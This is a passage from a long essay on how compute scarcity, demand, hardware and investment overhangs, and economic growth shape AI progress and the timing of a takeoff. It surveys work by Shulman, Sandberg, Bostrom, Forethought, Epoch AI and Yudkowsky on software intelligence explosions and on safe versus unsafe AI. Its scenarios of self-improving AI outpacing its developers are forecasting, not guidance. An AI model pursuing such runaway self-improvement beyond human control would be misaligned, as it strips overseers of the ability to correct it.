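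Distillation is the biggest problem for the comparison, because some of the capability of Chinese models may come from computing that American companies paid for. If computing were scarce everywhere, developers would have nobody to copy. According to Parekh, the US government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to block all three routes at once. If they succeed, the next few years will be a better test of how scarce computing shapes AI.

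Brookings, a US research institute, attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese companies to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities lead Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress.

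Scarce computing also holds a country back more than the lag in its best models suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. A country can use many of its chips to train one excellent model and then have too few left to run it widely. If it has a ninth of a rival's computing power, it can run only about a ninth as many copies of a given model. Parrack expects this to matter more as AI improves, because those copies could do AI research or work in the economy and the military.

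### How scarcity and demand direct research

Economists have a theory of why shortages lead to some inventions and not others, called directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu set out the standard version in 2002. Applied to computing power and human labour, it goes like this:

1. Inventors can work on making chips more productive or on making people more productive, and they choose whichever pays better.
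2. When chips are scarce, what they produce is expensive, so getting more out of each chip pays well.
3. When chips are plentiful, each improvement has more chips to work on, which also makes it pay well.
4. These two effects pull in opposite directions. The result depends on how easily chips and people can replace each other.

For a given state of technology, the profit from improving chips' productivity, relative to people's, is proportional to

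$(C/L)^{(\sigma - 1)/\sigma}$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing power, $L$ is the amount of labour, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose one country has nine times as much computing power per worker as another. If $\sigma$ is 2, chips replace people easily, and the profit from improving chips' productivity, relative to the profit from improving people's, is three times as high in the country with more computing power per worker. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, this relative profit is a ninth as high there. If $\sigma$ is 1, it is the same in both countries.

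DeepSeek's efforts to get more out of each chip are consistent with $\sigma$ being below 1, at least inside an AI company. The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic's research assumes $\sigma$ is exactly 1. One company's design choices cannot settle the value of $\sigma$, especially since a cheaper model also helps DeepSeek win customers.

Industrial robots provide better evidence that shortages influence which technologies people develop and adopt. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so an ageing population makes such workers scarce and robots more valuable. Countries where the number of people over 55 rose faster relative to the number aged 21 to 55 adopted more robots, and ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. These countries also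 produced more new automation technology. The effect was strongest in industries that depended most on middle-aged workers and had the most work that robots could do.

Fast-growing industries might attract young migrants and buy robots at the same time, which would distort the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier, which a recent boom could not have changed. The evidence for factories is fairly strong, but it may apply only partly to AI, because a welding robot can only weld, while a language model trained for one job often gets better at others.

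The ageing result also means that growth and demand for automation can move in opposite directions. An ageing country may grow slowly while its employers still want more machines to replace workers.

Economic growth raises wages, which makes replacing people with computers more attractive, but the falling price of computing has a much larger effect. If wages follow output, growing at 3% instead of 1% for twenty years leaves them 48% higher. Chips that improve by 49% a year raise the price of labour relative to computing by about as much in one year.

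### Which skills bring in money

Programming is one of the clearest sources of AI revenue. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. AI companies also use AI for their own programming, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising rapidly.

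Revenue can affect training because developers have to choose which skills a model practises and what counts as success. DeepSeek, for example, first trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, programming, work as an agent and following instructions. It rewarded each model for success in its own area, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

DeepSeek says its internal tests target the main uses of its chatbot and paid service, including Chinese writing, search and office work. The results suggest that this focus helped. V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7% of comparisons on everyday Chinese writing and lost 34.1%. On 30 Chinese office tasks, it beat or tied Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of blind comparisons by human judges. However, DeepSeek designed these comparisons itself, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the hardest Chinese writing prompts. V4-Pro also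 trailed the best American models on many general tests.

Chips also seem to be changing to suit demand. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing capacity, measured in operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and fast connections between chips, and a count of operations doesn't capture improvements in these.

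Still, revenue is only part of the explanation. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right, so programming and mathematics are easier to train than good judgement. Few customers pay for competition mathematics, but AI has improved very quickly at it. AI companies would also want good programming models for their own research even if nobody else bought them.

Programming is a large part of AI research, so customers who want cheaper software are paying AI companies to develop a skill that could speed up AI progress. If most of the money came from companionship or medical advice, a takeoff might come later, even with the same total revenue.

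### Who can afford to build

AI capabilities that only a few companies can afford at first soon become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

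The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a high price until competitors catch up.

Even a large difference in income is small compared with this. The table shows how long a buyer with a smaller budget must wait for the same capability.

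| Buyer's budget | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% smaller | 3 days | 5 days |
| Smaller by a factor of 1.8 | 3 months | 4½ months |
| Smaller by a factor of 10 | 11 months | 18 months |
| Smaller by a factor of 100 | 22 months | 3 years |

A typical year of economic growth therefore makes a given capability achievable a few days sooner. The second row shows the gap between an economy that grows at 4% for twenty years and one that grows at 1%.

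The 13-fold figure is uncertain. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Prices may also have fallen partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. And a test score leaves out much of the cost of real work, such as failed attempts and paying people to check the results.

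These are the costs of using AI, not of building it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research group concerned with AI risk, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $50 million after one year and $2.5 million after two. At twofold, it would cost $250 million after two years. If the cheaper model learns from the outputs of a larger one, these figures exclude the larger model's cost.

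Many builders can skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average. In 2025, open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The largest open models need much more equipment. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, far more memory than a home computer has.

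The cost of staying at the frontier is rising. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's even faster. Suppose that ten times as many companies have a tenth of any given budget, which is roughly how company sizes are distributed. Then a 20-fold fall in the cost of building last year's best model lets 20 times as many companies build one, while a threefold rise in the cost of competing at the frontier leaves only a third as many able to do so. Economic growth of 3% raises the number of companies in each group by 3%.

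So far, China has had many AI developers despite scarce computing. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Cheap methods and open models make it easier for many companies to stay only a few months behind the frontier without Anthropic's budget.

Europe shows that a large economy does not guarantee a place at the frontier. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (December 2025) found that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They also found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, had high electricity prices, and attracted little of the top AI talent and only a small share of the world's AI funding. European companies were about as far behind as Chinese ones, even though they could buy Nvidia's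 chips much more freely. This is another reason to doubt that export controls explain all of China's lag.

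## Computing power that accumulates before the software is ready

A world can have more computing power than its software can use well. Chips that serve customers today could run far more capable AI as soon as someone works out how to build it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. The first powerful system would then probably be followed by many more almost at once. If developers finish the software while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. Growth and investment before a takeoff help determine how much hardware is available when the software is ready.

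### The argument for a late, sharp takeoff

Some early forecasters expected hardware to settle the date of human-level AI. They reasoned that computers more powerful than a brain would become cheap within several decades and that the software would follow within another two, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would happen if software were the harder part. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises their argument, which goes roughly like this:

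1. Human-level AI needs rare new ideas, and researchers often have to wait for one experiment before they can plan the next. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years.
2. Hardware keeps improving while they search.
3. More hardware makes a finished AI more powerful, because it can run faster, think harder or work as more copies.
4. The later the software arrives, the more hardware it finds, and the more suddenly AI can speed up further research.

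If the software arrives early, the first human-level AI uses about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They have little left to run extra copies, so AI's contribution to research grows only as fast as they can add hardware. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual.

Sandberg argued that software was the obstacle, noting that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. This is good evidence that better hardware was not enough, but weaker evidence that software progress didn't depend on hardware, since better machines had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing.

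Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. He models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Spare hardware reduces the difficulty, because developers can make the AI more powerful just by running it on more machines. Giving an AI that runs on a personal computer a thousand times as much hardware would cost about a million dollars, but doing the same for one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more.

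Bostrom also explains that fast hardware progress makes an overhang more likely because programmers spend less time exploring what each generation of computers can do. They are therefore more likely to find the right approach after computers have passed the minimum power it needs. An overhang also helps small projects, which may then be able to afford enough computing power to compete.

Written knowledge, like hardware, could accumulate before AI can use it. Bostrom imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but so fast that it masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Language models already learn from enormous amounts of text, so future AI is unlikely to get much of this boost. A comment on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, suggests that the hardware overhang has probably gone too, and that overhangs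 are one-off events anyway. The comment is right that they are one-off events, because once copies of an AI fill the available chips, their number can grow only through more chips or greater efficiency. But its claim that the hardware overhang has gone looks doubtful now that the stock of AI chips has more than tripled each year since 2022.

### How many copies could run

A simple formula gives the size of a hardware overhang:

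copies = installed compute ÷ compute per copy

Suppose today's chips could run 10,000 copies of a human-level AI, but the software won't exist for another five years. If the stock of compute doubles every seven months in the meantime, it will be able to run 3.8 million copies, about 380 times the original 10,000. If the stock doubles every two years, it will be able to run only 57,000 copies of the same software, less than six times the original number.

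| Growth in compute during the five-year delay | Copies that can run at the end |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.8 million |
| 2.5-fold a year | 980,000 |
| 2.5-fold a year, interrupted by a two-year investment slump | 215,000 |
| Investment share fixed, output up 4% a year | 89,000 |
| Investment share fixed, output up 1% a year | 77,000 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 57,000 |

The slump from the earlier example, in which AI investment halves for two years, removes almost four-fifths of the copies. In the rows with a fixed investment share, chip performance per dollar is assumed to keep improving by 49% a year. Over five years, annual economic growth of 4% instead of 1% adds only about 16% more copies. The investment boom therefore affects the size of an overhang much more than ordinary economic growth does, unless that growth has continued for decades.

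During the delay, engineers might also learn to run all large models with less compute per copy, which would further increase the number of copies. But no single developer could use the world's whole stock of compute straight away, because rival companies own much of it and customers would still want some of the rest.

Modern AI also weakens the claim that an early human-level AI would be rare. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the computing power that trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens could produce about 100 trillion. If the training took three months and each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, the same chips could run about 250,000 copies. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at training. Still, developers who have just trained a model usually have enough chips to run a great many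 copies. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect developers of powerful AI to be able to run millions.

So even if the software arrives on time, a lot of hardware could already be available to run it. The main exception would be an AI that needs an enormous amount of computing for each answer, like the one in Kokotajlo's example whose thinking costs $10,000 an hour.

### Money and chips that nobody has put into one model

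In an investment overhang, developers know how to train a much larger AI model, and the money and chips for it exist, but nobody has chosen to use them that way. Training that model would produce a more capable AI. In a hardware overhang, developers have the chips but lack the software. Once they have the software, the chips mainly let them run more copies of an AI.

Anthropic appears to have an investment overhang, since a training run the size used for most of its 2026 models would cost less than 1% of its yearly compute spending. Spending a quarter of a year's budget on one training run would pay for about 40 times as much training compute. Based on an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues, that would lengthen the model's time horizon about fivefold without better methods.

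This is a rough guide at best, because the estimate comes from much smaller models and there might not be enough good data for such a large run. The chips are also already in use. Anthropic would have to give up experiments or paying customers to free them, and it presumably thinks those are worth more than a larger model. A government order or a race with a rival could change that judgement within weeks.

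Wealth not yet spent on chips takes years to have an effect, because factories and power supplies take a long time to build. Therefore, only the part of an investment overhang that already exists as chips could cause a sudden jump in capability.

### If computing helps to find the software

Shulman and Sandberg's argument works best if the date the software arrives doesn't depend on the amount of compute. If researchers find the software through experiments on large machines, more compute makes it arrive sooner. In the extreme case, it arrives as soon as the stock of compute reaches a certain size, say 98 times today's. That takes five years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 13 years if it doubles every two years. Either way, the same number of copies can run when the software arrives, so growth changes the date of the takeoff but not the amount of hardware available when it starts.

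The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose researchers would need five years to find the missing software with today's staff and chips, and their pace scales with compute to the power of 0.45, as in the formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic.

| Growth in compute | Arrival of the software | Copies on arrival, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.7 years | 12 times as many |
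| Doubling every 2 years | 3.7 years | 3.6 times as many |

In this case, faster growth brings the takeoff forward by a year. At takeoff, the faster-growing world still has enough hardware to run more copies of the AI than the slower world can at its own, later takeoff, but only about three times as many. If the software takes five years in both worlds, the faster-growing one can run 17 times as many.

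The evidence since 2010 mostly suggests that software progress depends on computing power, since the methods that succeeded use a lot of computation and AI companies devote many of their chips to experiments. But the jump in progress that came with reasoning models suggests that budgets still don't determine when some ideas are discovered.

### Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop AI from improving itself

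AI systems that can do AI research need chips to run on, and they may need many more for experiments. People disagree about whether such systems could keep accelerating progress without additional chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

Sceptics argue that nobody can tell which ideas work without testing them, so research would soon run short of compute however many AI researchers there were. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a precise version of this objection from Epoch AI. (Forethought is the research group where Davidson works.) It treats the pace of software progress, $Y$, as the product of research compute, $K$, and cognitive labour, $L$:

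$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$

As before, $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other, and both inputs start at 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the term for labour approaches zero as labour grows without limit. Without more chips, progress can then never be more than $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times as fast as today.

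| $\sigma$ | Top speed of software progress with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

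Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

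Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This might not help if only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, since those grow along with the models. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer such experiments, and methods have kept improving anyway. This is probably Forethought's best argument, though it doesn't rule out a limit that appears only when labour becomes far more plentiful.

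Forethought thinks $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds it hard to believe that the top speed is below 30 times today's. But the table's speeds assume that compute and labour matter equally at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, and companies divide their spending sensibly between compute and labour, the top speed falls from six times to less than three when $\sigma$ is 0.71, and from 32 times to less than eight when $\sigma$ is 0.83. Anyone who thinks these speeds are too low must believe either that compute is even easier to replace than Forethought's range suggests, or that the formula doesn't fit AI research.

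Direct evidence from AI companies hasn't settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. On this basis, the paper estimates $\sigma$ at 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of compute need not stop a software intelligence explosion.

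Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. With this model, they estimated $\sigma$ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software intelligence explosion would then be possible only if progress could already explode with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

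Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the model based on large experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant across companies and years.

The chips that run AI systems doing research could limit progress even if experiments do not. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI only becomes more efficient to run, the human tasks limit overall progress. If AI only learns to do more tasks, developers have to spread the same chips across more work. The acceleration sustains itself only if AI improves fast enough in both ways.

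Tadepalli measures each kind of progress as a return on research, which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. He estimates the return at 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high a forecast for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

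Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite such shortages. It defines one as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That is about five years of progress at the earlier growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives such an explosion about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

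Based on a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that AI research has not yet reached this stage. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it only around 9% more productive. An acceleration could also be brief if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if training involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half.

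In Tadepalli's model, more chips can make research faster, but the number of chips doesn't determine whether an explosion eventually happens. In Epoch AI's version, the maximum speed of progress rises in proportion to compute. If unlimited AI labour could make progress six times as fast with today's chips, it could make it about 12 times as fast with twice as many, or somewhat less if the experiments overlap. The number of chips built before takeoff therefore matters most if the sceptics are right.

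A shortage of chips might also be temporary, because better AI earns more money to buy chips for the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within a single company, long before AI has much effect on the economy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fully automating software research, with a small amount of automation elsewhere, could produce explosive growth and a singularity within six years. But that calculation leaves out bottlenecks, and chip factories take years to build.

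### Factories, robots and laboratories

Developers can copy a new AI onto existing chips much faster than anyone can build factories. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more and better robots, to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Until then, anything AI makes or tests in the physical world depends on existing machines and people.

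They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could tell each one what to do while it coordinated the whole factory. The best workers produce perhaps twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. If people who had lost office jobs also moved into manual work and doubled the number of manual workers, physical output could rise about tenfold.

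This estimate seems optimistic. Some firms are more productive because they have better equipment, which advice from AI cannot supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this, but twice as many workers sharing the same machines would still produce less than twice as much. A country that had built modern factories with room to add shifts would come closer to the full tenfold gain.

Robots would have to take over for output to grow much further. Davidson and Hadshar cite a count of about four million factory robots worldwide, and the latest doubling took six years. They guess that even with current physical technology, the number of robots could double about once a year if AI did all the thinking and robots did the physical work. At that pace, four million robots would become about a billion after eight doublings, or eight years.

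Experience would probably make robots cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles every three times the population doubles, eight population doublings take about five years instead of eight. Eventually, robots might multiply as fast as fruit flies, whose populations can double within days. Fruit flies show that small, complicated things can reproduce quickly, but the comparison is limited because they don't need to build factories to do it.

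A lead in the number of robots can be converted into a lead in time, as with computing power. If robots double in number every year, starting with 1.8 times as many puts an economy about ten months ahead. The same advantage in chips gives a lead of only six months, because compute doubles every seven months. Past growth could therefore give a longer lead in robots than in chips, if that growth went into factories and machines and not mainly into housing or services.

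Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop this growth, because economies have always found substitutes or better ways of mining. The long waits for gas turbines suggest that manufacturing capacity could be a problem sooner. Even with plenty of steel, an economy can go several years without enough machines and skilled workers to turn it into turbines.

Laboratory testing could hold AI back in a similar way. An AI might design thousands of new materials or drugs in a week, but researchers would still need equipment to test them, and some tests are slow however much equipment they have. A world with many well-equipped laboratories could turn more of those designs into working technology early in a takeoff.

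The country with the best AI may not have the most factories. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry. This seems possible if rivals can copy AI methods within months, as Chinese developers have often done, while a country without factories needs years to build them.

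## The argument that slower growth leaves more time for safety

If economic growth makes powerful AI arrive sooner, people have less time to learn how to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known version of this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (2013), where he concluded that slower growth was probably good news. FAI stands for "friendly AI", an AI whose goals stay good for people even as it makes itself more intelligent.

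Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should avoid opportunities to speed up economic growth. He disliked his own answer, because he had grown up believing that growth was a huge part of human welfare and still thought so in every other respect. He did not want anyone to slow the economy on purpose, which he thought would have very little effect and could be risky.

### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

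1. The long-run future depends mostly on whether people work out how to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI.
2. Safe AI needs a deep theory, and researchers have to find much of it one step at a time. Yudkowsky mainly had in mind a theory of how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. Researchers might also struggle to give it the right goals in the first place.
3. Developers can build unsafe AI by putting many people and computers to work at once, because they can combine many separate pieces without fully understanding the result.
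4. Economic growth provides more resources for both.
5. Growth therefore speeds up unsafe AI more than safe AI, and slower growth improves the odds.

The second premise is about serial depth, the number of research steps that must be done one after another because each depends on the last. Suppose a theory of safe AI needs six discoveries, each taking four years and building on the one before. The theory takes 24 years, however many people work on it. Suppose also that unsafe AI needs 2,000 person-years of work that developers can divide freely. If 80 people do this work, it takes 25 years, and the theory is ready a year before unsafe AI. If growth raises their number to 100, the work takes 20 years, and the theory comes four years too late.

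Yudkowsky expected people to reply that growth also funds safety research and produces more geniuses who could work on it. He answered that growth also funds AI research in general, most of which brings unsafe AI closer, and that more geniuses would work on that research too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a world growing at 4% a year or one growing at 1% had the better chance of developing safe AI. Output doubles about every 18 years at 4% and every 70 years at 1%. He preferred the slower world because he would rather have unsafe AI arrive in 2055 than in 2035, which would leave more time for safety research.

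Yudkowsky later suggested a more careful version of the question. He asked whether people would be better or worse prepared for AI if the world had reached its 2013 level of economic development in 90 years instead of 100, so that the date was only 2003. For example, the economy could have grown about 3.3% a year instead of 3%.

The two worlds are equally rich, but people in one have had less time to think. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) gives a more extreme example, in which medieval people advance so quickly that they are soon close to building AI. Their beliefs and institutions would improve quickly too, but probably not enough to make up for the centuries of experience they missed.

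In Yudkowsky's version, safety researchers lose much less than ten years, because the lost years are spread over the whole century. MIRI was only about 13 years old in 2013. If its history had shrunk by a tenth like everything else, it would have lost little more than a year. Older subjects that MIRI draws on, such as logic, would have lost more.

### Whether safe and unsafe AI are in a race

Under the first premise, safe and unsafe AI come from different research. One commenter asked Yudkowsky why the two would need different methods if only their goals differed. Another replied that developers can be sure of an AI's goals only if they understand how the whole system works, which favours clean and simple designs. With enough computing power, developers can also run a complicated system that nobody understands.

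Modern AI looks more like the second kind of system, but the companies that build it also try to make it safe. So the outcome now depends on whether developers can reliably control AI that could cause a catastrophe by the time it is built. More time still helps if they would otherwise be too late. But safety does not necessarily depend on a single theory, because imperfect methods might be enough for some systems and not for others.

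Yudkowsky also expected a very fast takeoff, in which one AI project improves itself so rapidly that it gets far ahead of everyone else. In that case, the outcome depends almost entirely on what its developers know when the takeoff starts. Christiano thought this kind of takeoff was unlikely. If takeoff is slower or involves many projects, people have more chances to correct mistakes, and how much theory they finish beforehand matters less.

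### Whether safety research has more steps in sequence

Nobody in the 2013 debate had measured how much of safety research has to be done in sequence. It is plausible that much of the mathematical theory Yudkowsky wanted would have to be, since later proofs often depend on earlier ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thought it would be harder to give an AI the right goals than to keep its goals stable. He saw choosing the right goals as the more philosophical problem, and thought the world had much less untapped talent in philosophy than in technical fields. A shortage of suitable people would also prevent more money from speeding up safety research, even if its steps did not depend on each other.

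Other commenters doubted the difference between the two kinds of research. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that might seem to need a single mind. Another suspected that people see their own work as more sequential than other people's. He suggested that researchers ask themselves whether they would rather have one copy of themselves working for a year or two copies working for six months. Those who prefer one copy for their own field but two for everyone else's may be biased.

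A third commenter thought that the need to do steps in sequence limited progress in computer chips more than it limited safety research. The chip industry had plenty of money and had probably already gained most of what it could by dividing up its work, while safety research had very little money. If so, faster growth might help safety research more. Research by Bloom's team partly supports this, because chip progress kept roughly the same pace while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. But progress might have slowed badly without the added researchers.

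In a podcast interview, Christiano also seems to have rejected the premise that safety work is harder to divide among researchers. A reply in the 2020 forum discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites the interview.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI research has sequential steps of its own. A training run contains many calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their numbers grow.

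Trammell compares this to a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. Better tools could raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

Trammell thinks a lack of people and money has usually held research back more than a lack of ways to divide the work. This supports Yudkowsky's third premise for the years when people do most AI research. Once AI systems can supply millions of researchers, the limits on dividing work could matter much more and might slow a takeoff or even prevent progress from accelerating indefinitely. Safety researchers would then have more time during the takeoff, regardless of how fast the economy had grown before it.

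An experiment could test the premise more directly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could do the same with safety problems and compare the results. But they would have to choose safety problems with a clear measure of success, and those may be the easiest to divide among many agents.

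### What happens if growth speeds up everything

If growth speeds up safety research and the rest of AI research equally, both succeed sooner but in the same order. Slower growth can help only if something important to safety depends more on the passing of time than on the size of the economy.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Dai gave an example in which unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000. The world does ten units of work a year on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. Unsafe AI then arrives in 100 years with no growth, but in about 35 years if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year.

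In both cases, researchers have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work when unsafe AI arrives. The benefit of slower growth in this example is more time for something else to change, such as governments or AI developers starting to take safety seriously. Dai thought faster growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but not by enough to make up for having fewer years.

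Yudkowsky added that the change might come from the social movements concerned with AI risk, which were growing faster than the economy. In the same example, if safety work grows by 12% a year because of these movements, while work on unsafe AI grows only as fast as the economy, safe AI takes about 48 years. Unsafe AI takes 41 years if the economy grows at 4% and 70 years if it grows at 1%, so safe AI comes first only in the slower economy.

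This advantage disappears if the slower economy also holds back the movement. If safety work grows by 7% a year instead of 12%, safe AI takes 73 years and comes too late even with 1% economic growth. One commenter thought this was the best argument against growth. He guessed that a faster economy helps such movements grow, though less than proportionally, but he knew of no way to measure the effect.

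Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, objected that growth could make research more sequential. If the economy grows while the population stays the same, each person gets more done, so one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. A researcher with a self-driving car and better tools has more working hours in a day, and so gets further before retiring, when a successor has to learn everything again. Grace compared this kind of growth to slowing down time, because people can do more before any given date.

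Whether Grace is right depends on where the growth comes from. Suppose that the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and that growth makes them and safety researchers more productive at the same rate. Unsafe AI arrives once each AI researcher has done a fixed amount of work, and by then each safety researcher has also done a fixed amount, however fast the economy has grown. Faster growth does not reduce the number of steps safety researchers can complete in sequence, and it saves some time on training successors.

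Grace's objection fails if growth mainly adds more AI researchers or more chips, because unsafe AI then arrives sooner while safety researchers think no faster. It also fails if growth saves time on routine work but difficult ideas still take years to develop, which Grace acknowledged could happen. Recent growth in AI research fits her assumptions poorly, since the leading companies have hired many more people and multiplied their computing power. AI assistants fit her assumptions better because they let each researcher do more.

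According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Carl Shulman pointed out that AI progress might be only loosely connected to economic growth. He also noted that rising incomes tend to go with peace and stable democracy. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter imagined a cold war between the United States and China that would slow the economy but speed up research with military uses. The commenter argued that research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything could influence it more than growth does. Yudkowsky agreed with this point.

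The investment boom since then shows how loosely economic growth and AI progress can be connected. If takeoff is three years away and compute doubles every nine months, slowing world economic growth from 4% to 1% a year until then would delay compute by about five weeks. That is far less than the 20 extra years Yudkowsky hoped for, and probably too little for even one more step in a theory where each step takes years.

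### Christiano's five steps

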